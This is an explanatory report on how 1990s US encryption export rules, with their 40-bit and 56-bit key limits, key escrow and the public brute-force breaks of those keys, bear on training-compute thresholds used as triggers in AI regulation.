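# What cryptography export controls suggest about compute thresholds as triggers for AI rules

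## What is a technical threshold, and what did encryption export rules measure?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1992 to 2000, the United States allowed ordinary encryption software to be exported freely only if its keys were short, at first 40 binary digits (bits) and later 56. Several laws on artificial intelligence now use a similar threshold. They begin to apply, or apply more strictly, once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic steps, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26.

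A technical threshold is a measurable number, written into a rule, that determines whether the rule applies. Key length and the amount of computing are both used this way. Lawmakers use thresholds in almost every field, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state's governor, lists several from US law. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Any part of a children's product that a child can reach may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead.

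### Quantity, number and trigger

Every rule of this kind specifies a quantity (such as a bank's assets), a number ($250 billion), and a consequence of crossing that number (closer supervision). The consequence, or trigger, can be anything from a one-page notice to a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes much the same distinction between a threshold's metric and its function.

The parts can go wrong separately. A regulator can raise a number that is too low, but no number will help if the quantity has little to do with the danger. The harm from a badly placed line depends on what it triggers, since a short notice creates only some unnecessary paperwork, while a ban can close a market.

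Lead is unusual among these examples because the law measures the harmful thing itself. A bank's assets, by contrast, stand in for the damage that its failure would do, which no one can measure beforehand. An easily measured quantity that stands in for what lawmakers care about is called a proxy.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver explained the reasons for using a technical threshold by comparing the US rule that made airline pilots retire at 60 with two alternatives. One would ground any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The other would use long tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. The age rule is easy to understand. Pilots can apply it to themselves, airlines can enforce it for the government, and disputes are few and short. The "unreasonable risk" rule sounds closer to the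 aim, but two officials may read it differently, and each case is open to argument and expert evidence. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use.

The age rule is clear, but that clarity comes with two kinds of error. The rule grounds many pilots over 60 who could fly safely (over-inclusion) and leaves some unfit 55-year-olds in the cockpit (under-inclusion). The aviation regulator knew about the first error. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, the regulator replied that no test could yet measure each pilot's fitness well enough, and apparently judged that retiring some good pilots was less harmful than an accident. In Diver's view, exceptions only partly solve the problem, because someone must define who deserves one, and hearing the requests takes up much of the effort that the simple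 rule saved.

A proxy can also let developers know in advance whether a rule will apply to them. An AI developer can estimate the computing needed to train a model before training starts, because the budget depends on it, but can test the model's abilities only once it exists and learn its effects on society only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a duty about how to handle training data comes too late for a developer who discovers after release that the rule applies. The report's other practical tests for a threshold are whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check the result.

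In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. The study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, observed that under a clear rule the affected parties tend to go "right up to the line" and may look for ways to design around it. Rules that depend on an official's judgment avoid this problem, but they work only if the companies trust the official.

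### Keys and brute-force search

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and the key is a secret string of bits that determines how the procedure scrambles it. A 3-bit key has 8 possible values: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A fourth bit can be 0 or 1 after each of these, so a 4-bit key has 16. Each additional bit doubles the count, so ten more bits multiply it by 1,024.

Someone without the key to an encrypted message can try every possible key, which is called brute-force search. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to opening a safe by dialling one combination after another. On average, the right key turns up halfway through. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72,000 trillion, which is 65,536 times as many. A machine that tests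 a million keys a second would take 13 days to try all the 40-bit keys and roughly 2,300 years to try all the 56-bit ones. Doubling the machine's speed halves both times, as does shortening the key by one bit.

Blaze and colleagues note that encrypting a message with a 128-bit key typically takes hardly any more computing than encrypting it with a 40-bit key.

But key length sets only an upper limit on strength. A badly designed cipher may have a shortcut that lets an attacker skip most of the search, and a badly built product can end up using only a fraction of the possible keys. The National Research Council committee found a Danish program that used a 56-bit cipher but made the key from eight typed characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters had some 209 billion possible keys, fewer than a fifth of what a true 40-bit key allows. A rule based on the cipher's nominal key length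 would have classed this program with far stronger ones.

The 40-bit and 56-bit limits applied to symmetric ciphers, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. The same rules also mentioned 512-bit keys, but these were not stronger. They were for public-key systems such as RSA, in which a public key encrypts and a related secret key decrypts. Software commonly uses such a system to deliver the shared key for a symmetric cipher. An RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and an attacker can look for those primes, which takes far less work than trying every possible key. Blaze and colleagues therefore put public-key lengths at ten or more times the symmetric length for equal security. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), equate 64 symmetric bits with about 650 public-key bits. Symmetric and public-key lengths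 can't be compared directly, and no simple formula converts one to the other.

### Lists, licences and exceptions

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. A control list names the items, and a licence is the permission, which the exporter normally has to apply for. A licence exception is a standing permission to export items that would otherwise need a licence. It applies "under stated conditions", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the current US export authority for civilian goods. A technical threshold can appear in the control list, where it decides whether an item needs permission at all, or among the conditions of an exception.

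In the early 1990s the United States kept two export control lists under separate statutes: the Munitions List, which covered arms, and the Commerce Control List, which covered dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). A 1996 comparison by a National Research Council committee shows that being on one list rather than the other made a great difference to a product's company.

| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
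|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | State | Commerce |
| Basis for listing an item | Inherently military character, in broad categories | Performance, in technical parameters |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Equal products on sale abroad | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
| Appeal to a judge over a licence | No | Yes |
| Periodic review of listed items | No legal duty | Legal duty |

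Encryption was on the Munitions List mostly for historical reasons. After the Second World War, Diffie and Landau write, cryptography was almost entirely a military technology. According to the National Research Council, knowledge of it in the United States was still largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, into the 1970s. The list was worded broadly enough to cover any device or program able to keep information secret, so when banks and software companies began to need encryption, their products fell under the same heading as military cipher machines. Officials could learn little from the technology itself about which products were military, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer, as Diffie and Landau put it, "is indistinguishable from one adequate to protect a top-secret message".

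The State Department formally decided what was a munition and who received an export licence. On cryptography, it acted on advice from other parts of the government, above all the NSA. *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says that the NSA advised on how an export would affect national security, based on how sensitive the product was and who would use it. The NSA, whose own work strong encryption made harder, therefore had the main say over which encryption could be exported. Companies often could not learn why a licence was refused, because the reasons might be secret.

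A company unsure which list applied could ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination. The ruling depended partly on key length. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys and one of two approved ciphers could move to the Commerce list if it met certain other conditions. The government then reviewed the product once, and the company could usually sell it abroad without asking again. Software with longer keys generally stayed a munition, and the State Department weighed each application, though it was more lenient toward some buyers, such as banks. In Diver's terms, the 40-bit limit worked like a retirement age, while the review of software with longer keys worked like an "unreasonable risk" rule.

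The State Department could easily check whether a product ran the approved cipher correctly. According to the National Research Council committee, it sent the company some test data and a random key, and the company encrypted the data with its product and sent back the result. If the result matched the known answer, the product passed.

From talks with senior officials and its own deliberations, the National Research Council committee concluded that the export controls had two main purposes: to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, and to give the government a way to watch and influence what companies were developing. The first purpose reflected a wish to keep unbreakable encryption from people whose communications the United States wanted to read. The 40-bit limit was an imperfect proxy for that aim, because an official can't tell from key length who will use a product. On this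 view, the limit was over-inclusive when it applied to an ordinary foreign manufacturer, and the government partly corrected for this by allowing keys of any length in products built only for banking or money transactions. The limit could also be under-inclusive, because encryption weak enough to export could still hinder surveillance. An intelligence agency scanning much of the world's traffic has a fraction of a second to judge whether a message is worth recording, and Diffie and Landau argue that encryption of any strength on even a few percent of that traffic would have been a formidable barrier.

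### Training compute

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

FLOP here means a number of operations. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s or FLOPS, the operations per second that chip makers quote as a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about a thousand of these chips a year, running continuously at full speed, and 10^26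 would take about ten thousand.

Sources differ on which operations to count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because when they wrote, later adjustments usually took around 1 percent as much computing and other companies often made them. The European Union's AI Act also counts later steps that improve the model before release. The choice matters more now because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports, reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards good results, has grown in relative importance. So has the computing a model uses when it answers, which is not part of training.

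Training compute serves as a proxy for risk through a chain of links. More compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting its data, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because more people rely on them. Each link is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They add that a low threshold would cover harmless models and a high one would miss dangerous ones.

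They also count it as an advantage that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, could confirm a developer's figure. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European and American rules it examined relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A bit of key length and an arithmetic step are very different quantities, but both kinds of rule put a number on a technology whose costs fall fast. Blaze and colleagues used the rule of thumb that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so the same budget could search keys one bit longer every 18 months. In AI, chips also improve, and better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. The question in both cases is whether a number that lawmakers fix in one year still separates the same products or models a few years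 later.

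## How were the 40-bit and 56-bit limits chosen?

The 40-bit limit came out of private talks between the software industry and the US government in 1992. A National Research Council committee later looked for a technical reason for the figure and found none. The 56-bit limit of 1996 was the key length of a cipher already in wide use. The government offered it only to companies that promised to build products whose keys the authorities could obtain.

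### From single licences to a number

Until 1983, American companies needed a separate State Department licence for each export of encryption. The department then began to issue licences that covered many buyers, and by 1990 it had transferred control of all products that only checked identities or detected tampering to the Commerce Department. For software that kept data secret, officials decided product by product whether to transfer control. *Communications Privacy* (1993), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, found that the government generally kept its detailed export criteria secret. Companies inferred them from earlier approvals and refusals, or asked the NSA about products they were still planning.

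In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered the State Department to take dual-use goods off the Munitions List unless this would endanger significant national security interests. The items under review included mass-market encryption software, which anyone could buy in a shop. According to GAO, the State and Defense Departments first agreed to keep it on the list. In January 1992 State changed its position, arguing that nobody could control the export of such widely available programs. Defense objected, the NSA appealed to a senior State Department official, and the software stayed on the list. The members of CoCom, a group of mostly Western states that jointly restricted strategic exports during the Cold War, had already agreed in 1991 to drop such software from one of their embargo lists.

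Pressure from Congress brought the NSA to a compromise. As *Reason* magazine reported in *Code Words* (1992), Representative Mel Levine had introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. The NSA was by then negotiating with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body with more than a thousand members. In *Re: PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement* (1992), a message sent to a mailing list on secure email in June 1992, the programmer and privacy campaigner John Gilmore wrote that the talks had fallen through at about the time they became public. He complained that the draft allowed only ciphers that one company owned and outside cryptographers had never examined. The talks must have resumed, because the two sides reached agreement on 17 July.

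Under the new procedure, the State Department would quickly transfer mass-market software to the Commerce list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. The software could deliver that key encrypted with an RSA public key of at most 512 bits or another symmetric key of at most 64 bits. It had to prevent users from changing the cipher or the key lengths. A program containing both ciphers could not apply them to the same data, which ruled out strengthening the encryption by using one after the other. By 1 September 1992, RSA Data Security was advertising a toolkit for programmers and telling software vendors that they could now develop a single version of a program for the whole world (*BSAFE 2.0 Announced*, 1992).

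These technical conditions never appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. The State Department set them out in its own document and first printed them in its newsletter in October 1992. It could therefore change the numbers without asking for public comment.

### Why 40 bits?

The National Research Council committee thought the 40-bit figure most likely came from political compromises among all the parties. In *NSA allows encryption*, a news report on the agreement, Garfinkel described 40 bits as the longest key the NSA would accept. So it is fairly clear that the NSA held the number down, but we can only infer why it stopped at 40.

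Many outsiders concluded that the NSA could easily break keys of that length. Eugene Spafford, a computer-security expert at Purdue University, told Garfinkel that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or had approved something it knew how to break. The article's figures suggest that a large company could have broken a 40-bit key on its office machines in the year of the agreement. A computer executing 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break one message, and NeXT, a computer maker, estimated that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. The National Research Council committee saw a problem with the outsiders' reasoning, however, because if customers assume that the NSA can break any exportable cipher, the government and industry can never agree on a key length that customers will trust.

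Breaking one message in a day is also very different from reading a country's traffic. An engineer who worked on Lotus Notes, a program for office email and shared documents, made this point in *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), a post to a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers. Even if the NSA could break a 40-bit key for 25 cents, the engineer argued, it could not afford to search every encrypted message for keywords, since a million messages would cost $250,000. A 56-bit key would raise the price to about $16,000 per message, and the NSA could read only the messages it had picked out in advance. On this view, 40 bits kept wholesale reading expensive but possible, while 56 bits would have ended it. The engineer supposed the 25-cent figure for the sake of argument and thought it too low, and the post defended a deal that Lotus had just made with the government. Still, the argument explains the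 NSA's resistance to 56 bits better than the idea that the agency could not break a 56-bit key at all.

The 512-bit limit on RSA keys puzzled people too, because 512 bits did not look weak enough to break quickly. In *Thoughts on 15 day CJ crypto*, a programmer signing as Eric (1994) suggested that the limit helps someone trying all the 40-bit keys to recognise the right one. Recognising it is hard if the original message looks like random data, but the encrypted message also carries the correct key, encrypted under the recipient's public key. The searcher can encrypt each promising candidate with that public key and see whether the result matches, which is quick when the public key is short. Eric's explanation is a guess, and the test fails if the software mixes random data into the key before encrypting it.

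The parties published no method for revising the 40-bit limit. According to GAO, a representative of the National Security Council, which advises the president, was to meet the software industry twice a year, and one of the listed topics was whether to lengthen keys as computers became faster. The arrangement GAO described had no formula or deadline and did not oblige the government to act. However, Rubinstein (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Ira Rubinstein*, told Congress on behalf of Microsoft and other software companies that the government had committed itself in 1992 to regular increases, and that the limit was still 40 bits.

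Regular increases in the limit might not have satisfied the companies anyway. Blaze and colleagues used a rule of thumb that keys need one more bit every 18 months to keep pace with faster computers. Under that rule, the limit would have reached only about 43 bits by the end of 1996. In 1992, the Software Publishers Association had asked for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal government's cipher for unclassified data, whose 56-bit key made it much stronger than an adjustment for faster computers would have allowed.

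### Clipper and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, another way for the government to keep access to encrypted messages. A third party holds a copy of a user's key, or the parts needed to rebuild it, and gives it to the authorities when the law allows. The government can then read a message without searching for the key, so the key's length has little effect on its access.

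The first version was the Clipper chip, which the NSA had developed for telephones. Each chip encrypted calls with a secret NSA cipher and had its own key, which the government would split into two parts. The administration chose the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, to hold the parts in separate databases. Officials with legal authority to listen to a call would combine both parts. NIST had turned down the NSA's proposal in 1990 because NIST wanted a public cipher that could also run as software.

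The scheme appealed to officials. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history by Jarvis and Martin based partly on interviews, quotes the NSA's former general counsel, Stewart Baker, on Vice President Al Gore's reaction. Gore had said that other options required "very difficult compromises", while key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue". Software companies saw little benefit for themselves. In a June 1993 statement that Mulivor (1993) circulated as *SPA Press Release*, the Software Publishers Association warned the administration not to use Clipper as an excuse to delay easing the export rules. It said DES was still nearly impossible to export.

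The administration adopted Clipper in 1994 as a standard for sensitive but unclassified government calls, but could not persuade industry to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) explains that companies objected especially to the government holding the keys. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls this the final blow to the chip.

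The administration kept the idea of escrow and began offering longer keys to companies that accepted it. In August 1995 it proposed to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved agent, which could be a private firm, held the keys. According to W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, the software also had to refuse to decrypt messages from products without escrow. Software sold on these terms could not have read much of the encrypted mail that customers already received.

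Lotus, which belonged to IBM, made its own deal with the US government in January 1996. It could export Notes with 64-bit keys if it gave the government access to 24 bits of each key. As IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) explains, officials then had to break only the remaining 40 bits. Anyone else had to break all 64, which meant nearly 17 million times as many possible keys. At the Lotus engineer's supposed price of 25 cents to break 40 bits, an outsider would have to spend about $4 million per message. Foreign customers got better protection against thieves and competitors, but the US government could break their messages as easily as before. Ray Ozzie, the developer of Notes, called the deal a short-term solution that Lotus had been desperate enough to negotiate.

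### 56 bits in return for a promise

In July 1996 the Clinton administration announced a revised scheme in which private firms, or sometimes the user's own organisation, would hold the means to recover keys. It now preferred the name "key recovery", partly because the arrangement could also help a user who had lost a key. On 1 October it announced that companies could export products using DES or an equally strong cipher for up to two years if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery.

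The 56-bit limit was the key length of an existing standard, DES. According to the Congressional Research Service, IBM had finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971 and reportedly shortened the key to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA, when the government sought a national standard. The government adopted the shortened version as DES in 1977. In 1996, commercial customers expected DES-strength encryption. The National Research Council committee had recommended in May of that year that the government make encryption of that strength easy to export and update the level periodically.

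The administration described its plan as broadly consistent with the committee's advice. This was partly true of key length, but the committee had also advised the government not to promote escrow aggressively, because the technology was unproven. The new permission to export 56-bit products depended on key recovery, escrow's successor. A company had to submit a plan for developing and marketing key recovery products, and the government would review its progress every six months before renewing the licence. After two years, exports of 56-bit products without key recovery were to stop, apart from service and support for existing customers. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length from the start, and companies could still export mass-market software with 40-bit keys.

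The same 56-bit program could therefore be legal to export for a company that had filed a plan and illegal for one that had not, although the NSA would find both copies equally hard to break. A 128-bit program with key recovery faced no key-length limit. Kehl and colleagues describe the longer key lengths as a bargaining chip, and the terms support that description.

The administration also hoped to influence the encryption Americans used at home, where the law set no limit on its strength. Most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions of a product, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so an export rule could change what they sold in the United States. Some companies took the offer. Jarvis and Martin report that eleven, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance in October 1996 to develop key recovery, and that it grew to more than fifty members.

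On 15 November 1996 President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, which transferred commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce issued the detailed rules on 30 December. For encryption, the order released Commerce from its usual duty to consider whether equivalent products were on sale abroad, and it gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on export policy. Rubinstein complained that the transfer had not changed the substance of the controls, and that the demand for business plans and half-yearly reviews would put companies off. Sellers of mass-market software said the rules called for customer information they did not normally collect.

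### Exceptions for particular users

Officials also made exceptions for buyers they trusted. Before 1996, the State Department extended the leniency it showed banks to foreign companies under American control that wanted encryption for their own use. The department did not write this practice into its regulations or say how far above 40 bits a key could go, though it often approved DES.

Sellers often could not find out in advance whether the government would count a foreign buyer as American-controlled, and so eligible for such an exception. The National Research Council committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's customer-support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the usual exception did not readily apply.

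In May 1997 the Commerce Department announced that companies could export products designed specifically for financial transactions, such as home-banking software, with keys of any length and without key recovery. It explained that banks were already legally required to provide information and had reliably answered lawful requests from investigators. So the government could do without a weak key when it trusted the user to hand over the data. For general-purpose products used between banks, it still wanted the manufacturer to promise key recovery, and it limited the export permission to two years.

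The administration dropped the wider demand for such promises in 1998. BXA, the Commerce Department bureau that then ran export controls, made the change in an interim rule on 31 December. Companies could now export 56-bit products to almost every country after one technical review, without a key recovery plan or progress reports. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, the change also allowed public keys of up to 1,024 bits. The government made the 56-bit permission permanent just as the original two years ran out, five months after a privacy group publicly broke a 56-bit key.

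The same policy allowed longer keys for more kinds of user. American companies could send encryption of any strength to their foreign subsidiaries for internal use. Insurers, health organisations and, with some restrictions on use, online merchants received the favourable treatment that banks already had. These exceptions still excluded embargoed countries.

### The Wassenaar limits

A limit that bound only American companies left foreign companies free to sell stronger products. In December 1998 the United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country successor to CoCom, agreed on common key-length limits. Members keep shared lists of sensitive goods, and each applies them through its own export laws.

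The new Wassenaar limit for encryption in general was 56 bits, but members had to review exports of mass-market products only if their keys were longer than 64 bits. This tightened the rules for mass-market software, whose export had not been restricted at all under the earlier Wassenaar rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had persuaded other governments to adopt limits where many had none, although each government still decided how to apply them. When the United States brought the Wassenaar limits into its own rules in January 2000, it was also dropping key-length limits for most commercial buyers.

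### Limits and conditions, 1992 to 1998

| Date | Key length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 40 bits with RC2 or RC4; RSA keys up to 512 bits for delivering the key | Mass-market software; one quick review |
| August 1995 (proposal) | Up to 64 bits | An approved agent holds the keys |
| January 1996 (Lotus Notes only) | 64 bits | The government gets access to 24 bits of each key |
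| December 1996 | 56 bits | Key recovery plan; review every six months; permission ends after two years |
| December 1996 | Any length | Product includes key recovery |
| May 1997 (announced) | Any length | Product made specifically for financial transactions; one review |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | One review; no key recovery plan; embargoed countries excluded |
| December 1998 | Any length | Exports to US companies' subsidiaries and certain other users; one review |
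| December 1998 (Wassenaar) | 56 bits in general; 64 bits for mass-market products | Members review exports above these lengths under their own laws |

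## How did faster computers make the limits obsolete?

Researchers and hobbyists publicly broke a 40-bit key in August 1995 and a 56-bit key in June 1997. In January 1999 they found a 56-bit key in less than a day. Computers improved throughout those years, but the attackers gained far more speed by using thousands of machines at once and by building chips designed only to test keys.

### Breaking 40-bit keys

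The export version of Netscape's web browser protected each connection with a 40-bit key. In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of one encrypted connection on a mailing list and challenged readers to decrypt it. Two efforts found the key at almost the same time in August. According to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, one had to try more than 99.6 percent of the possible keys because it started at the wrong end of the range. The other, by the French computer scientist Damien Doligez, tried just over half of them in eight days, averaging 850,000 a second.

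Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at French research institutions. In a news report, *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), Netscape put the cost of the computing time at around $10,000. The company added that the same machines would need another eight days to read a second message, and that thieves had cheaper ways to get credit card numbers. Doligez agreed that the technical implications were "almost zero". Blaze and colleagues counted the cost as nothing, because the computers would otherwise have stood idle. Later that August, about 200 people working together broke a second recorded connection in under 32 hours.

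In January 1997 RSA Data Security began offering prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the 40-bit contest in about three and a half hours using some 250 idle university machines. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) gives the speed as 100 billion keys an hour, which is fast enough to try every 40-bit key in 11 hours. A group organised from Zurich then found a 48-bit key in 13 days. RSA announced that 3,500 computers had taken part, according to *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data* (Farber, 1997).

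### Breaking 56-bit keys

RSA's best-known 56-bit contest used DES, the federal cipher whose key length the government had just adopted as its new export limit. DESCHALL, a volunteer project led by the programmer Rocke Verser, won it in June 1997. A central computer sent out blocks of keys over the internet, and each volunteer's machine tested its block when it was idle. In *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, Curtin and Dolske (1998), who helped run the project, say that the central computer was a slow PC on a modem-speed connection and that the project got its computing power at essentially no cost.

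*DESCHALL Press Release* (Gering, 1997) reports that about 78,000 computers took part in the DESCHALL project at some point. The project peaked at 14,000 computers in one day and 7 billion keys a second. It had tried almost a quarter of the keys when an ordinary PC in Salt Lake City found the right one. That PC tested 250,000 keys a second, so it would have needed about 9,000 years to try every possible key alone.

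Gering thought the announcement had backfired because its emphasis on the size of the effort had let the news media conclude that DES was secure. Government officials used the result in the same way when they testified to Congress. EFF's *Overview*, a chapter of a 1998 book by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, quotes their testimony. Nine days after the break, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said that an effort on that scale would not help in a kidnapping case. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, said that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years against a 64-bit key.

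Crowell's figure was much too high. Adding eight bits to the key multiplies the work by 256, so DESCHALL's 96-day search would have taken about 67 years. Trying every 64-bit key at the project's average speed would have taken less than 300 years. According to Clayton, a later volunteer project had tried 60 percent of all 64-bit keys by October 2001, after about four years.

Ordinary computers are poorly suited to searching for DES keys, though Freeh's point about them was reasonable. A search repeats one simple operation on different keys, and a chip can contain many copies of the circuit that performs it. Wiener (1997), in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, calculated that 21 custom chips of a design then feasible would match all of DESCHALL's computers combined.

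EFF built such a machine to answer the officials. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes an ordinary PC controlling about 1,500 custom chips. The chips rejected nearly all the wrong keys, and software on the PC checked the rest. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time. They budgeted $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials, and the project ultimately cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine won another RSA contest in 56 hours, testing an average of 88.8 billion keys a second.

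An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could use a machine like EFF's more easily than a volunteer network. Whitfield Diffie, who co-wrote the 1996 key-length report, said in EFF's press release that "vast Internet collaborations cannot be concealed", so they are useless for attacking real secrets. In tests, EFF's machine also found the keys to encrypted Word and Excel documents when all that was known about them was which program had created them.

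In January 1999 EFF's machine joined distributed.net, a volunteer network that had broken a DES key in early 1998. EFF (1999) reported that the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Luck shortened the search, which covered only 22 percent of the keys, according to statistics in *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins* (Schear, 1999). To correct for luck, the last column below gives the time each project would have needed to try half the keys at its average speed.

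| Date and project | Key | Time taken | Share of keys tried | Average keys per second | Time for half the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995, Doligez | 40 bits | 8 days | Just over 50% | 850,000 | 7.5 days |
| August 1995, about 200 volunteers | 40 bits | 32 hours | 47% | 4.5 million | 34 hours |
| January 1997, Goldberg | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | About 32% | 28 million | 5.5 hours |
| June 1997, DESCHALL | 56 bits | 96 days | 25% | 2.1 billion | 195 days |
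| February 1998, distributed.net | 56 bits | 39 days | 88% | 19 billion | 22 days |
| July 1998, EFF | 56 bits | 56 hours | 25% | 88.8 billion | 4.7 days |
| January 1999, EFF and distributed.net | 56 bits | 22 hours | 22% | 199 billion | 2.1 days |

A machine testing 88 billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 12.5 seconds and every 56-bit key in about 9.5 days.

### What each attacker could afford

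Blaze, Diffie, Rivest, Schneier, Shimomura, Thompson and Wiener had estimated the cost of such attacks in January 1996, before any public break of DES. They considered idle computers, reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy, and custom chips. Custom chips were the cheapest per key but required the largest upfront investment. The figures below assume idle computers for the first attacker, reprogrammable chips for the next two and custom chips for the rest.

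| Attacker | Budget | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Almost nothing | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Casual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
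| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The report recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. Even with custom chips, the richest attacker in the table would need about 70 days and $19 million to break each 75-bit key. The report applied its 18-month doubling rule to data that must stay secret much longer, such as medical records. There are just over 13 doublings in 20 years, which the report rounded up to 14 extra bits, and it recommended 90 bits for new systems.

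The report also estimated that a custom machine in constant use for three years would break 40-bit keys for a tenth of a cent each and 56-bit keys for $38 each. Reading a million messages would cost $1,000 if they were encrypted with 40-bit keys and $38 million if they were encrypted with 56-bit keys. The Lotus engineer who defended the company's 1996 deal had made the same kind of comparison with an assumed price of 25 cents. The report's lower price for 40-bit keys makes mass reading of 40-bit traffic look even easier.

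These estimates warrant some caution. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body, commissioned the report, and IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) noted that it was apparently the product of a one-day meeting. Clayton considers the report's speeds for reprogrammable chips optimistic, but correcting them would change the required key length by only a couple of bits.

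EFF's machine provides a check on the report's estimates for custom chips. By those estimates, a $210,000 machine should have found a DES key in about four hours on average. EFF designed its machine to take four and a half days, roughly 25 times as long. That is a large error in money or time, but it amounts to less than five bits of key length because each added bit doubles the work. With that correction, the report's recommended key length against an intelligence agency would still have been about 70 bits.

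### Two bits every three years

Under the 18-month rule, a fixed limit loses two bits of protection every three years, so the 16 bits between the two export limits should add 24 years of protection. Doligez took eight days to find a 40-bit key in 1995. A comparable effort should not have been able to find a 56-bit key as quickly until 2019, but EFF's machine could do it by 1998.

The 24 years run from the date an attacker can break a 40-bit key to the date the same attacker can break a 56-bit key, not from the date a government adopts the longer key. When the United States began to allow 56-bit exports in December 1996, 40-bit keys had already been too short for some time, so much of the 24 years had passed. In the 1996 report's table, 56 bits was only one bit, or 18 months of progress, more than was needed against a small business, and already four bits less than was needed against a corporate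 department with $300,000.

DES fell short of the 1996 report's standard even when the government first proposed it in 1975. By the report's rule, 75 bits in 1995 were equivalent to 61 bits in 1975, five more than the DES key had. The government had heard the objection that the key was too short. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, record that participants in a 1976 workshop estimated that a machine to break DES would cost from $20 million to $200 million. The participant who gave the highest figure said that nobody would ever build one. The workshop concluded that 48 bits were too few for most uses but that 56 were "adequate at present" for business.

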